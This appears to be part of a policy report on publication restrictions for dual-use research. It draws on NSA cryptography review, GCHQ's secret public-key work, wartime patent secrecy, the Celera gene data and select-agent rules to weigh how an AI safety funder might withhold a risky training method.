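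The better-known example began in 1940, when the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. The paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, but Ptak, a bookseller who has written about it, describes it as publicly invisible after it appeared. In 1942 Flerov searched foreign journals for responses and found none. He also noticed that the leading American and British specialists had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin, arguing that this silence showed the Americans were working on a bomb.

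Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so nobody can say how much Flerov's letter mattered. But the letter shows that withholding every paper on a subject can reveal its importance. A foundation that withholds one training method while its grantees keep publishing related work would reveal less than one that suddenly stops a whole research group from publishing.

### Leonard Adleman's grant

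Szilard wanted secrecy more than his government did. In cryptography, the government wanted secrecy and the researchers resisted.

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a different key for decoding it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical version in 1977, now called RSA. It works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot feasibly recover them from the product.

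This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The results were dual-use, since publishing them could help foreign governments hide their messages but could also help banks and businesses guard against thieves and spies. The sensitive mathematics included questions as basic as how to factor a whole number.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work and was about to host a conference on the subject. He warned that publishing and exporting such papers might break arms-control law. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised against letting two graduate students speak, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students stood on stage while Hellman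 presented their papers, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, but they would not tell him.

#### The offer to take over the funding

The NSA could also influence research before anyone wrote a paper. In 1977 an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) records that the NSF kept the right to decide and said it would not accept an objection without reasons.

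On 14 August 1980 an NSF official told Adleman by telephone that the NSF would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". The NSF would pay for his work on chip design and on how hard certain number theory problems are to compute, but not for his cryptography, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983). The next day the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called to offer NSA funding for the cryptography.

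Inman told *Science* that the NSA wanted to start funding such research and that Adleman's proposal looked like a good place to begin. But Wallerstein reports that Inman had also written to the NSF to warn that openly publishing the probable results of Adleman's and Rivest's proposed research would seriously harm national security.

Adleman had applied to the NSF for funding, but he refused NSA money because he worried about the terms the agency might attach. He feared that if the NSA wanted to classify his results and he objected, it would cut off his money and he would have no fair way to appeal. "In the present climate, I would not accept funds from the NSA," he said in an article reproduced in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

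The NSF approved Adleman's proposal that December, with new terms:

- He had to tell the NSF immediately about any result that might require classification.
- Before releasing such a result, he had to give the NSF the option of reviewing it.
- He had to delay publication during the review, for up to sixty days.
- If the government classified the result, he had to help secure his notes and papers.

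These terms required notice and a sixty-day hold, backed by the government's power to classify. The NSF could not block papers merely because it disliked them, and it had no authority to classify anything itself. Adleman still had to judge which results might need classification, although the people who knew what the NSA considered dangerous would not tell researchers.

The Christian Science Monitor objected in December 1980 that the NSF's policy covered every field the foundation funded, not just cryptography. MIT, where Rivest worked, also objected to the wording in Adleman's award. It thought the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists. The two sides agreed on different language, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981. The negotiation may not have delayed his work much, because he had mistakenly applied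 a year early.

#### The proposal that the NSA had missed

The NSA had reviewed and approved the earlier NSF proposal that paid for Rivest's work on RSA. The proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", according to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine.

This is strong evidence against relying on review at the proposal stage. The reviewers belonged to the world's leading codebreaking agency, had a direct interest in stopping the work, and were looking at a small field. A programme officer at an AI foundation would have less expertise and a vaguer idea of what to look for. MIT had received 7,000 requests for the report describing RSA by the time the NSA noticed Adleman's later proposal.

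### The voluntary review scheme

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a nine-member group to find a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess the need for secrecy without classified evidence, which its members had not sought clearance to see.

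The Public Cryptography Study Group proposed a trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would reply promptly and explain any requested change as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or accept the result.

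George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. He feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and thought that weak protection for private communications endangered the country more than published research did. A panel advising the NSF called the scheme "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage" to American research. The Christian Science Monitor's June 1981 article *A 'threat' to free research* pointed out that any competent mathematician in the relevant fields could do the work.

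#### How many papers the NSA challenged

By 1982 researchers had sent in about 46 papers, and the NSA had raised security concerns about two. Wallerstein says the authors and the agency settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau counted 35 papers, also with two challenged. In a second article, *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988), Landau put the total at more than 500. The agency would no longer give exact figures, but said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had decided not to publish because of an NSA request.

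The scheme therefore seems to have delayed very little research directly. The figures exclude people who avoided the subject, left something out before submitting a paper, or never sent their work to the NSA. They also do not measure the value of the unpublished work. Landau found that relations between the agency and computer scientists had become fairly comfortable, although some researchers still thought that voluntary review discouraged work in the field.

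The NSA was less satisfied. It worried that a breakthrough might become public, especially because authors sent papers to journals at the same time as to the agency. Once a journal had sent a paper to reviewers, the NSA could no longer be sure of keeping it secret. The alternative would have been to delay every paper until the NSA had read it, although it found only one or two in fifty troubling.

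Inman told Stanford Magazine that the scheme lasted about a decade before the growing use of cryptography overwhelmed it. Foreign governments and companies had adopted the new methods more slowly than he expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. Hellman's worry about insecure commercial computers, however, had come true. Inman said that in hindsight he would have concentrated on getting good protection to American companies quickly.

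Wallerstein left open whether the scheme would suit other fields, but noted that cryptography was unusual. It had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency understood both the mathematics and its uses. He thought that in other areas of science, the government would find it far harder to judge a paper's effect on national security. AI researchers publish thousands of papers, though an AI funder could reduce the number it has to review by covering only its own grantees' work.

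The NSA also kept some influence over grants. According to the NSA's internal history, Inman secured a promise that the Office of Naval Research would coordinate its funding with the agency. An academic cryptographer quoted in *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* says the NSA tried to stop his NSF award in 1996, and he learned of it only because an annoyed programme manager refused to block it and told him. Rejected applicants often receive no such explanation, so nobody outside the agencies can count the cases.

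### How long public-key cryptography stayed secret

In January 1970 James Ellis, at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, described the idea of public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman thought of it. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method essentially the same as RSA. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until December 1997.

| Discovery | In secret at GCHQ | Published by outsiders | Lag |
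|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| A practical method based on prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |

These lags are far longer than the four months in the earlier break-even example. If AI developers needed three years to rediscover a training method, a one-year restriction would delay them for the whole year. If a month's delay to developers matters as much as a month's delay to safety researchers, giving even a few safety researchers early access would make the restriction worthwhile.

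AI developers would probably need less time to rediscover a withheld result. Few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas thousands of well-funded researchers now look for better ways to train AI models. The cryptography case is also famous because outsiders eventually matched the secret work. GCHQ or the NSA may have made other discoveries that nobody has rediscovered, and this case can't show how many. The two H5N1 groups, by contrast, reached similar results at almost the same time.

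The table also shows that GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's idea to a practical method, while outsiders took five months to do the same after Diffie and Hellman published. By his own account, Cocks solved the problem within a day of hearing about it, so the difficulty at GCHQ seems to have been that too few suitable people knew about the problem. A foundation that shares an unfinished safety idea with four approved groups runs the same risk, because the person who could make it work may be a student in a different group.

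#### Who lost protection meanwhile

Banks, businesses and private citizens faced real threats in those years and might have used public-key cryptography to protect themselves. For example, Landau wrote that the Soviet Union eavesdropped on calls to and from the Department of Agriculture and used what it learned to buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973.

Earlier publication would not have protected those calls quickly, because computers were slow and expensive and the callers weren't using any encryption. Inman found little commercial demand even after the methods became public. GCHQ's secrecy probably made little difference to ordinary users' protection before 1976, but it did delay the slow work of building products and persuading people to use them.

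Secrecy also delayed outside testing. RSA is secure only if factoring is hard, which mathematicians haven't been able to prove. Confidence in RSA rests largely on decades of failed public attempts to break it, and those could not begin until somebody published the method.

GCHQ kept its work secret for another 21 years after others published the main idea in 1976. During those years, the secrecy mainly delayed credit for its researchers. Ellis died in November 1997, a few weeks before the public learned what he had done. A grant agreement can avoid such delays by ending a restriction automatically when somebody else publishes the result.

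### The Corson report and its middle category

The cryptography dispute was one of the cases before the panel that wrote *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report. American officials wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was gaining military technology through open universities.

The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but that very little of it came through open scientific communication. Much more came through espionage, illegal trade and legal purchases of equipment. A Soviet engineer who obtained a working machine learned manufacturing details that scientific papers usually left out.

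The panel thought the government should leave almost all university research unrestricted and classify the rare work that needed it. It also identified a small grey area for which limited controls might be suitable. A technology had to meet all four of the following conditions:

1. It is developing quickly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
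3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

The fourth condition concerns independent rediscovery. The imagined training method would probably meet the first condition and might meet the second, but it would fail the fourth if laboratories in several countries were close to finding it.

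For government contracts in this grey area, the panel proposed that researchers send certain manuscripts to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would have sixty days to ask for changes, and the university would keep the final decision. Although the panel was considering rapid Soviet military gains, it proposed only this notice clause and didn't think that unclassified university research called for an approval clause.

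The National Academies describe the Corson report's recommendations as the basis for NSDD-189, but the 1985 directive left out the report's middle category. Events between the report and the directive help explain the omission. *Publication Restrictions in Federal Research Contracts* (Dreier, 2003) recounts how the Defense Department restricted talks on unclassified but export-controlled work, and how a 1984 directive ordered protection for "sensitive, but unclassified" information without defining it precisely. Critics feared that officials could apply the label to almost anything. The 1985 directive addressed this concern by making classification the normal means of control.

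Later experience supported the critics. In 1997 a congressional commission counted at least 52 different protective markings on unclassified government information, and under Navy guidance from 1995, all unclassified information that the service processed counted as sensitive. The Corson panel's four conditions were much narrower, but keeping officials from widening such a category takes continual effort.

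### The Defense Department's 2002 draft

The attacks of September 2001 revived the question. That November the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that NSDD-189 remained government policy. Three months later the Defense Department circulated a draft that would have required researchers to get its approval before discussing or publishing findings from any unclassified research it sponsored.

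The draft went much further than the NSF's terms for Adleman. It covered conversation as well as publication, and it applied to all military-sponsored research, however harmless. Many academics objected, and the department had withdrawn the proposal by the end of May.

Individual contracts continued to cause trouble. In one case Dreier describes, a government agency proposed a clause requiring prior approval, and the university replied that the clause conflicted with national policy. The agency then offered a clause allowing publication with thirty days' notice for review and comment. This let officials point out a danger but left the decision with the researchers, as the Corson panel had recommended for its grey area.

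### Keeping classified work off campus

Some universities accept classified work but keep it physically and administratively separate from their main campus. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department on an air force base in Lexington, Massachusetts, and Johns Hopkins University runs its Applied Physics Laboratory on a separate site in Maryland. These laboratories employ professional staff, control who enters and can accept publication terms that the university would refuse on its main campus.

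An MIT faculty committee defended this arrangement in a 2002 report, *In the Public Interest*. The committee recommended that MIT keep classified research off campus and that no student should need a security clearance for thesis work. Dreier cites the report as an example of university policies that forbid sponsors from vetoing publication.

Keeping classified research in a separate laboratory protects the openness of the campus but creates problems for students. Foreign students generally can't get a US security clearance, so they can't join the classified projects. American students can work at the laboratory, but they still need a thesis that examiners can read and future employers can judge. A professor who spends half her time on secret work has less to offer students who need publications.

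Classified research is peer reviewed, but only by people with both a clearance and an official need to see it. Outsiders may notice what these reviewers miss. In the early 1990s the NSA designed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls while preserving a way for the government to decode them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype based on the same system and found a weakness that the agency's own reviewers had either missed or accepted. Users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

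Researchers in a secret organisation can receive credit through promotions, internal papers and the respect of colleagues, but this credit helps them less when they apply for jobs elsewhere. Breit's plan to publish withheld papers with their original dates was a partial remedy. The *Physical Review* printed the paper announcing plutonium in 1946, five years after it was submitted. Established scientists could wait that long for recognition more easily than doctoral students could.

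The foundation in the imagined AI grant could adopt a version of this arrangement by paying an independent laboratory to develop risky training methods under an approval clause, while the university group measured how far agents drift and published freely. The university would avoid the clause that endangers its export exclusion, but the laboratory would have to manage export controls for its own unpublished work. It would also need its own staff, computers and security, which a $500,000 grant wouldn't support for long.

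The arrangement also wouldn't help much if the open project unexpectedly produced the training method. The foundation could pay to move the code to a restricted laboratory, but the students who wrote it would still know how it worked.

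## Measured effects of secrecy and access rules on later research

Four studies compare restricted knowledge with similar knowledge that stayed open. They cover wartime patents, scientific contact between enemy countries, human genes, and laboratory work on dangerous pathogens. The comparisons are meant to estimate how much later work would have appeared if nobody had withheld the results, which the case histories cannot show.

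### What wartime patent secrecy hid

In July 1940 Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors under an order could not disclose their inventions without permission, and they had no patent because the office stopped examining their applications. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the Second World War, about one for every 25 applications, and cancelled nearly all those still in force on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this mass cancellation to estimate the effects of secrecy.

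The orders worked much like an approval clause with no deadline and no appeal. Staff from four agencies read the applications, and any one agency could impose secrecy. Lifting an order early required the other agencies to agree, which took two to six months, and officials tended to leave orders in place out of caution. One reviewer said he used two criteria, neither of which covered the loss to other American inventors: whether the invention bore directly on the war, and whether the enemy could use the information.

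Gross tested whether the secrets had spread by tracking 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Nearly 100 of these came from secret patents. He tracked all of the stems in the text of non-secret patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than the others. Their use jumped that year and stayed higher afterwards.

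Secrecy therefore seems to have kept the inventions out of public view. The patent orders may not fully explain this, because the government also classified much of its own research. The absence of a word from print also does not show what a foreign intelligence service had learned.

### Follow-on inventions and sales

Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross compared secret patents filed early in the war with those filed near its end, measuring each year's secret patents against open patents of the same technical class and year. Secret applications from 1940 took about two and a half years longer to be granted than comparable open ones, while he found no clear difference for applications from 1945. For both secret and open patents, he checked whether any later patent cited them. Patent examiners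 added most of these citations, to identify closely related earlier inventions.

| Patent holders | Change in the chance of any later citation, secret patents filed in 1945 compared with 1940 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | +3.0 percentage points | 2.7 |
| Without wartime research contracts | +12.9 points | 4.4 |
| With wartime research contracts | −1.6 points | 4.0 |

The standard error measures statistical uncertainty, and a 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate. For holders without contracts, the range is roughly 4 to 22 points, so longer secrecy probably reduced follow-on invention. For all patents together, the effect could easily be zero.

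Inventors could ask permission to show a secret application to named, reliable people, and research contractors could seek approval to share theirs, especially with military suppliers. This sharing may be why the contractors' inventions lost no citations. But contractors also had a government customer and government money, and Gross did not measure who read which application. For a funder considering restricted release, the difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that a list of approved readers can protect later work.

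The missing citations would mostly have come from inventions filed three or four years after the secret one. The gap faded in later years, which Gross takes as a sign that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the original ideas. The technical fields with the most secrecy orders also grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been limited, though he had no clean comparison for whole fields.

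To measure commercial use, he checked the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10 per cent of the new chemical terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in a given catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by the 1949 edition the two groups did not differ significantly. This suggests that secrecy delayed sales by several years, but the evidence comes from one company, and customers may have bought substitutes from others.

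Patent holders also moved to other fields. Gross estimated that a holder whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than one with almost none (standard error 9 points), after allowing for their pre-war records. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s, long after the orders had ended. Among holders with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap in 1946–50 was 67 points (standard error 15). Some holders may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thought it more likely that they reduced their research, because large companies would have been quicker to switch to trade secrets, yet small ones reacted most.

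These results are hard to apply to grants, mainly because a secrecy order also took away patent rights and sales. An inventor who could not earn anything from radio antennas had good reason to leave the field, even if anyone could have read about them. A university group under a publication condition would lose readers and credit but would usually have been paid already. The citation records also begin only in 1947, so they miss inventions that followed quickly during the war.

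In a 2020 working paper, Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri studied orders under the peacetime secrecy law of 1951 and also found fewer follow-on inventions, including after the orders had ended. This makes it less likely that wartime conditions alone explain the wartime result, although the same difficulty about patent rights remains.

### Scientists who lost the best foreign research

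The First World War provides better evidence of how losing access to other people's results affects researchers, because it did not cancel anyone's right to profit from an invention. The fighting interrupted contact between scientists on the two sides, and Allied scientists afterwards boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the effects of this separation, which lasted from 1914 to 1926, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*.

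The researchers first checked whether the exchange of ideas had fallen. Scientists cited recent foreign work less often, but they might have read enemy papers and refused to cite them. The researchers therefore also compared the wording of paper titles, using a statistical method that recognises related words. Titles became less similar after 1914, which suggests that scientists had lost contact with one another's ideas as well as the wish to cite them.

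The main comparison is between scientists who had relied on frontier research from abroad and those who had relied on it from home. Both groups lived through the war, so general shortages and military service should not by themselves explain a gap between them. The scientists who depended on foreign work produced less Nobel-nominated research. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

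Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who relied on the top 1 per cent of research as among those who relied on the top 3 per cent. Both declines are estimates, and the uncertainty in each affects the ratio between them. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the greater importance of the best papers than for the exact size of the difference. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines.

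A good reviewer will tend to withhold important results, as the patent officials did. Gross found that secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. A foundation that restricts only 5 per cent of its grantees' papers could therefore withhold a much larger share of what other researchers need.

However, the war and the boycott that followed were far harsher than any grant condition. They disrupted conferences and correspondence as well as access to papers, and together they affected whole countries for twelve years. Withholding one training method for six months would presumably do much less damage. Scientists who relied on foreign research may also have lost foreign equipment or co-authors, which would make the loss of papers look more harmful than it was.

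### Two years of restrictions on a gene

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the private company Celera raced to sequence the human genome. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that they used different methods, so each sequenced some genes before the other. Celera let others see its sequences, but its contracts stopped users from passing on the data and required companies to negotiate terms for commercial use.

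The restrictions on a gene lasted at most two years, ending when the public project sequenced it again. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes from the two sources by counting later scientific research on each gene and the development of products such as diagnostic tests.

Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by about 20 to 30 per cent relative to comparable open genes. This range covers estimates from several methods of comparison and is not a confidence interval. The statistical uncertainty around each estimate is wider.

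Williams concluded that the effects persisted after the restrictions had ended. One plausible reason is that early users of an open gene developed tests, collected patients' samples and trained students, which made it easier to keep studying the same gene. Similarly, if a safety method stays restricted for six months while other AI researchers build software around an alternative, they may have little reason to switch once the restriction ends.

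The main concern is that the two sets of genes differed from the start. Scientists may have pressed the public project to sequence the genes they already found interesting, leaving Celera with less interesting ones. Williams therefore also followed individual genes as they moved into the public domain, which controls for fixed differences between genes. Genes that became more interesting for other reasons at the same time could still distort the result.

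Heidi Williams and Bhaven Sampat reported in 2019 that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research or products. They compared successful patent applications with unsuccessful ones, and found that the patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them. This result limits how far Williams's earlier Celera estimate extends but does not overturn it, because patenting a gene discloses its sequence, whereas Celera's contracts limited how people could use and share its sequences. The difference suggests that the terms of access may matter more than ownership. A foundation that let a university own a method but restricted its code would be closer to the Celera case, in which later research fell.

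The citation gap in the wartime patent study faded after a few years, but the gap in gene research in the Celera study persisted. A funder should therefore not assume that other researchers catch up as soon as a restriction ends, though neither study shows how quickly AI researchers would do so.

### The cost of controlling who takes part

Restrictions can also apply to the people doing the research. US rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, let laboratories publish but control who may hold the material. The rules began after a man with white supremacist ties used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by post in 1995. Congress tightened them after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories must register, and the government checks the background of anyone who will have access. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had registered, according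 to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015).

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined papers on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus from before and after the stricter rules. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. Their most striking result was the fall in papers per million dollars of US research funding, which Morse reported for all three organisms.

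| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered by the rules) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarised the loss as a two- to fivefold increase in cost. The range comes from the difference between the two pathogens, not from statistical uncertainty about either. Because the comparison organism also became more expensive to study, dividing each pathogen's increase by that organism's leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

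Even the smaller factors probably overstate the effect of the rules. Money for anthrax and Ebola research rose sharply after 2001, and a new laboratory can spend for years before it publishes anything. Some of the money may also have gone to vaccines and drugs, which a count of papers misses. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had helped design the original rules, argued that the regulations alone could not explain the increase. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the rules from that of the funding boom, because the two began at almost the same time and there is only one comparison organism.

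#### Researchers who joined and left

Despite the rules, more researchers published on the two pathogens after 2002, more newcomers entered the field each year and more institutions worked together. Research did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to. However, more authors also left and were replaced by others. Dias and colleagues saw no such increase in turnover among researchers on *Klebsiella*.

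Higher turnover could mean that paperwork drove experienced people away, or that temporary funding attracted people who published once and returned to their usual subject. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by counting names on papers.

The record on foreign collaboration was mixed too. The journalist Bob Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that Elizabeth Casman, one of the researchers, said the rules had inhibited work between American and foreign scientists. In the published analysis, however, joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola and fell only for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That decline is surprising because the rules mainly concern possession of those bacteria. Perhaps scientists avoided foreign partners even when the law did not require it, but the paper counts cannot establish their motives.

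Interviews give a better idea of how the rules slowed researchers. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that in 1998 she had needed about a month to get clearance for the most secure laboratory. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months to begin training in a less secure one. Her group had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany that had been taken from an American soldier who died. The Army adds its own requirements to the federal rules, so researchers at other laboratories may wait less.

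A clearance process that long would take up between a quarter and three eighths of a two-year AI grant. At the anthrax averages, $500,000 would have paid for about eight papers before 2002 and one or two afterwards. This change in cost is a less useful comparison for AI, because much of the new spending went on guards, cameras and walls. An AI group holding back some training code would need secure computers and a record of who had used them, which should cost far less.

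For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) spoke to researchers, safety staff and companies about the select-agent rules and the DURC policies. They heard of institutions that had stopped select-agent work because of its cost, admitted fewer visiting scientists or trained fewer people. They also heard that delays had led some researchers to choose unregulated subjects, much as the wartime patent holders had moved to other fields. But they spoke to a limited number of people and did not try to estimate how common these responses were. They found little or no quantitative data on lost expertise or scientific knowledge.

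They also noted that an estimate of a review policy's burden should include every proposal that somebody has to check, including those the policy turns out not to cover. An AI foundation that restricted one paper in fifty would still add some work and delay to the other forty-nine.

### Separating harmful uses from protective ones

All four studies found some cost to later research. The restrictions took away different things, however, and left different people with access.

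| Study | What people lost | Who kept access | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Disclosure, patent rights and sales | Inventors, officials and approved contacts | Patents, citations, new words and catalogue entries |
| Iaria and colleagues | Most contact with science in enemy countries | Scientists in the country or alliance that produced the work | Nobel-nominated research and new words |
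| Williams | Free use and sharing of gene data | People who accepted Celera's terms | Research and products for each gene |
| Dias and colleagues | Easy access to pathogens | Cleared staff in registered laboratories | Papers, authors, collaborations and funding |

None of these counts distinguishes harmful uses from protective ones. Suppose 100 papers would have built on a result useful for both safety and capabilities, 60 of them about safety and 40 about capabilities, and a restriction prevents 25. The count falls by a quarter whether those 25 were all about capabilities, as the funder intended, or all about safety, in which case the restriction did only harm.

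The patent study comes closest to measuring both the benefits and the harms of secrecy, because Gross examined whether it hid the inventions and whether it reduced follow-on patenting. But he judged concealment by how widely people used new words, which doesn't show whether Germany or Japan built fewer weapons. He also counted each American follow-on patent the same, whether it was for a weapon, a defence against one or a household product.

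A study that could settle the matter for AI would need to record when safety researchers and capability developers each obtained the result or found a substitute. The break-even access calculation depends on those two delays, and the four studies measure neither. People who did not know which results had been restricted would have to sort the later work into safety, capabilities or both. Counting papers would miss companies that used a method in their products without publishing anything about it, so some companies would have to let an independent auditor see when they adopted the method.

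The study would also need comparable results that nobody withheld. Funders could create them by taking manuscripts on which reviewers were undecided and randomly choosing which to publish immediately and which to hold for six months. Random choice would avoid the problem in the patent data, where officials had picked the most important inventions. Randomizing would be unethical for a paper that might enable mass casualties, but easier to defend for a training method whose benefits and dangers seemed about equal.

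Such an experiment would have to be large because citation counts vary greatly between papers. In the patent data, the average count was 4.6 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 5.7. If later AI work varied as much, an experiment would need about 380 manuscripts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent fall. Comparing the fall in safety work with the fall in capabilities work would require more manuscripts. A single foundation is unlikely to have even 760 borderline manuscripts, so several would need to use the same rules and share their records.

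#### Which study is closest to a grant condition

Of the four studies, the one on Celera examines the restriction most like a grant condition. Celera, a private organisation, used contracts to restrict particular results for a limited time, and the restriction on each gene ended when someone else made the same information public. The earlier theory supports ending a publication condition in a similar way. Celera also let people see the data but limited what they could do with it, which is one way to run a restricted release.

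Celera's terms are only partly comparable to a publication condition, because they bound the people who used its data, whereas a publication condition binds the researchers who produce the result. Celera also wanted to earn money from its sequences, and the genes had not been selected for being dangerous. The wartime patent office is a better comparison for the choice of what to restrict, since its reviewers read individual inventions and tried to judge who might misuse them.

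A foundation could reasonably take the 20 to 30 per cent loss in the Celera study as a warning that even a short, partial restriction can substantially reduce later research, but it should not use that figure as an estimate of how much safety research would be lost. An AI method may become obsolete in less time than Celera's restrictions lasted, in which case a two-year hold could leave it nearly worthless to the excluded researchers. A hold of a few weeks might have almost no effect, particularly if the safety groups most likely to use the method already had it.

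## Contract records and surveys: who accepts publication conditions

Publication conditions can also change who does the research, because universities and scientists can refuse money that comes with them. The best American record of such refusals comes from the university associations COGR and AAU, which twice counted restrictive clauses at the same 20 research universities.

### Two counts at the same universities

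Staff at each university filled in a web form whenever a federal award or federally funded subcontract contained a troubling limit on publication, foreign researchers or access to results. The first count ran from August 2003 to February 2004, and the second covered the last six months of 2007. The "defence clause" in the table is the standard Defense Department term requiring official approval before any release.

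| Type of clause | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence clause | 47 | 44 |
| Other limits on publication | 58 | 47 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Export control clauses | No separate category | 26 |
| Other limits on access or release | 4 | 37 |
| Total | 138 | 180 |

The total rose by 30 per cent, but limits on publication fell from 105 to 91. The increase came from other terms, such as export control clauses, background checks and government ownership of data or software. COGR and AAU thought officials and contractors had become more cautious. They also acknowledged that universities had become better at spotting restrictive language and that the second web form recorded it in more detail.

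Neither count shows what share of awards carried a restriction, because nobody recorded the awards without one. The first count began with 180 reports of clauses that somebody had found troublesome, and the task force discarded 42 as outside its subject, leaving 138. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Universities Balking at Federal Contract Secrecy Provisions* (2006) described this result as 138 restrictions found in a review of 180 contract records, which could be misread as a rate of 77 per cent.

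The counts exclude reports of restrictions from private foundations and from companies spending their own money, so they provide no direct evidence about how universities respond to a private AI funder. Universities could also object that federal agencies' clauses conflicted with NSDD-189, an argument that doesn't apply to a foundation.

*Troublesome Clauses* (Hardy and McKeown, 2008) reported that 39 of the 44 defence clauses in the second count had reached universities through subcontracts. Restrictions had also begun to appear outside contracts, with eight grants and seven cooperative agreements in the 2007 count. One State Department grant contained almost the same confidentiality clause that Stanford had defeated in court sixteen years earlier, and the recipient university negotiated a change.

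No later count of these 20 universities appears to be public. Hardy and McKeown expected the partnership that ran the second web form to keep collecting cases, but did not say how often it would report them. The existing figures also predate the 2013 revision of the defence clause, so they may not reflect how universities handle the current version. Outsiders would struggle to make a new count. MIT says it does not let funders make proposals secret, but The Intercept (2025) reported that the university restricted access to its internal grant database after students used it to identify contracts with the Israeli military.

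### What universities did with the clauses

Universities changed most of the clauses before accepting an award.

| Outcome | 2003–04 | Share of settled cases | 2007 | Share of settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiated | 60 | 52% | 84 | 61% |
| Accepted as proposed | 40 | 35% | 38 | 28% |
| Award refused | 15 | 13% | 16 | 12% |
| Still pending | 23 | – | 42 | – |

The fall in acceptances is small enough to be due to chance. The pending cases are a larger source of uncertainty. If universities eventually refused all 42 pending cases from 2007, the refusal rate would be 32 per cent of the total, and if they refused none, it would be 9 per cent.

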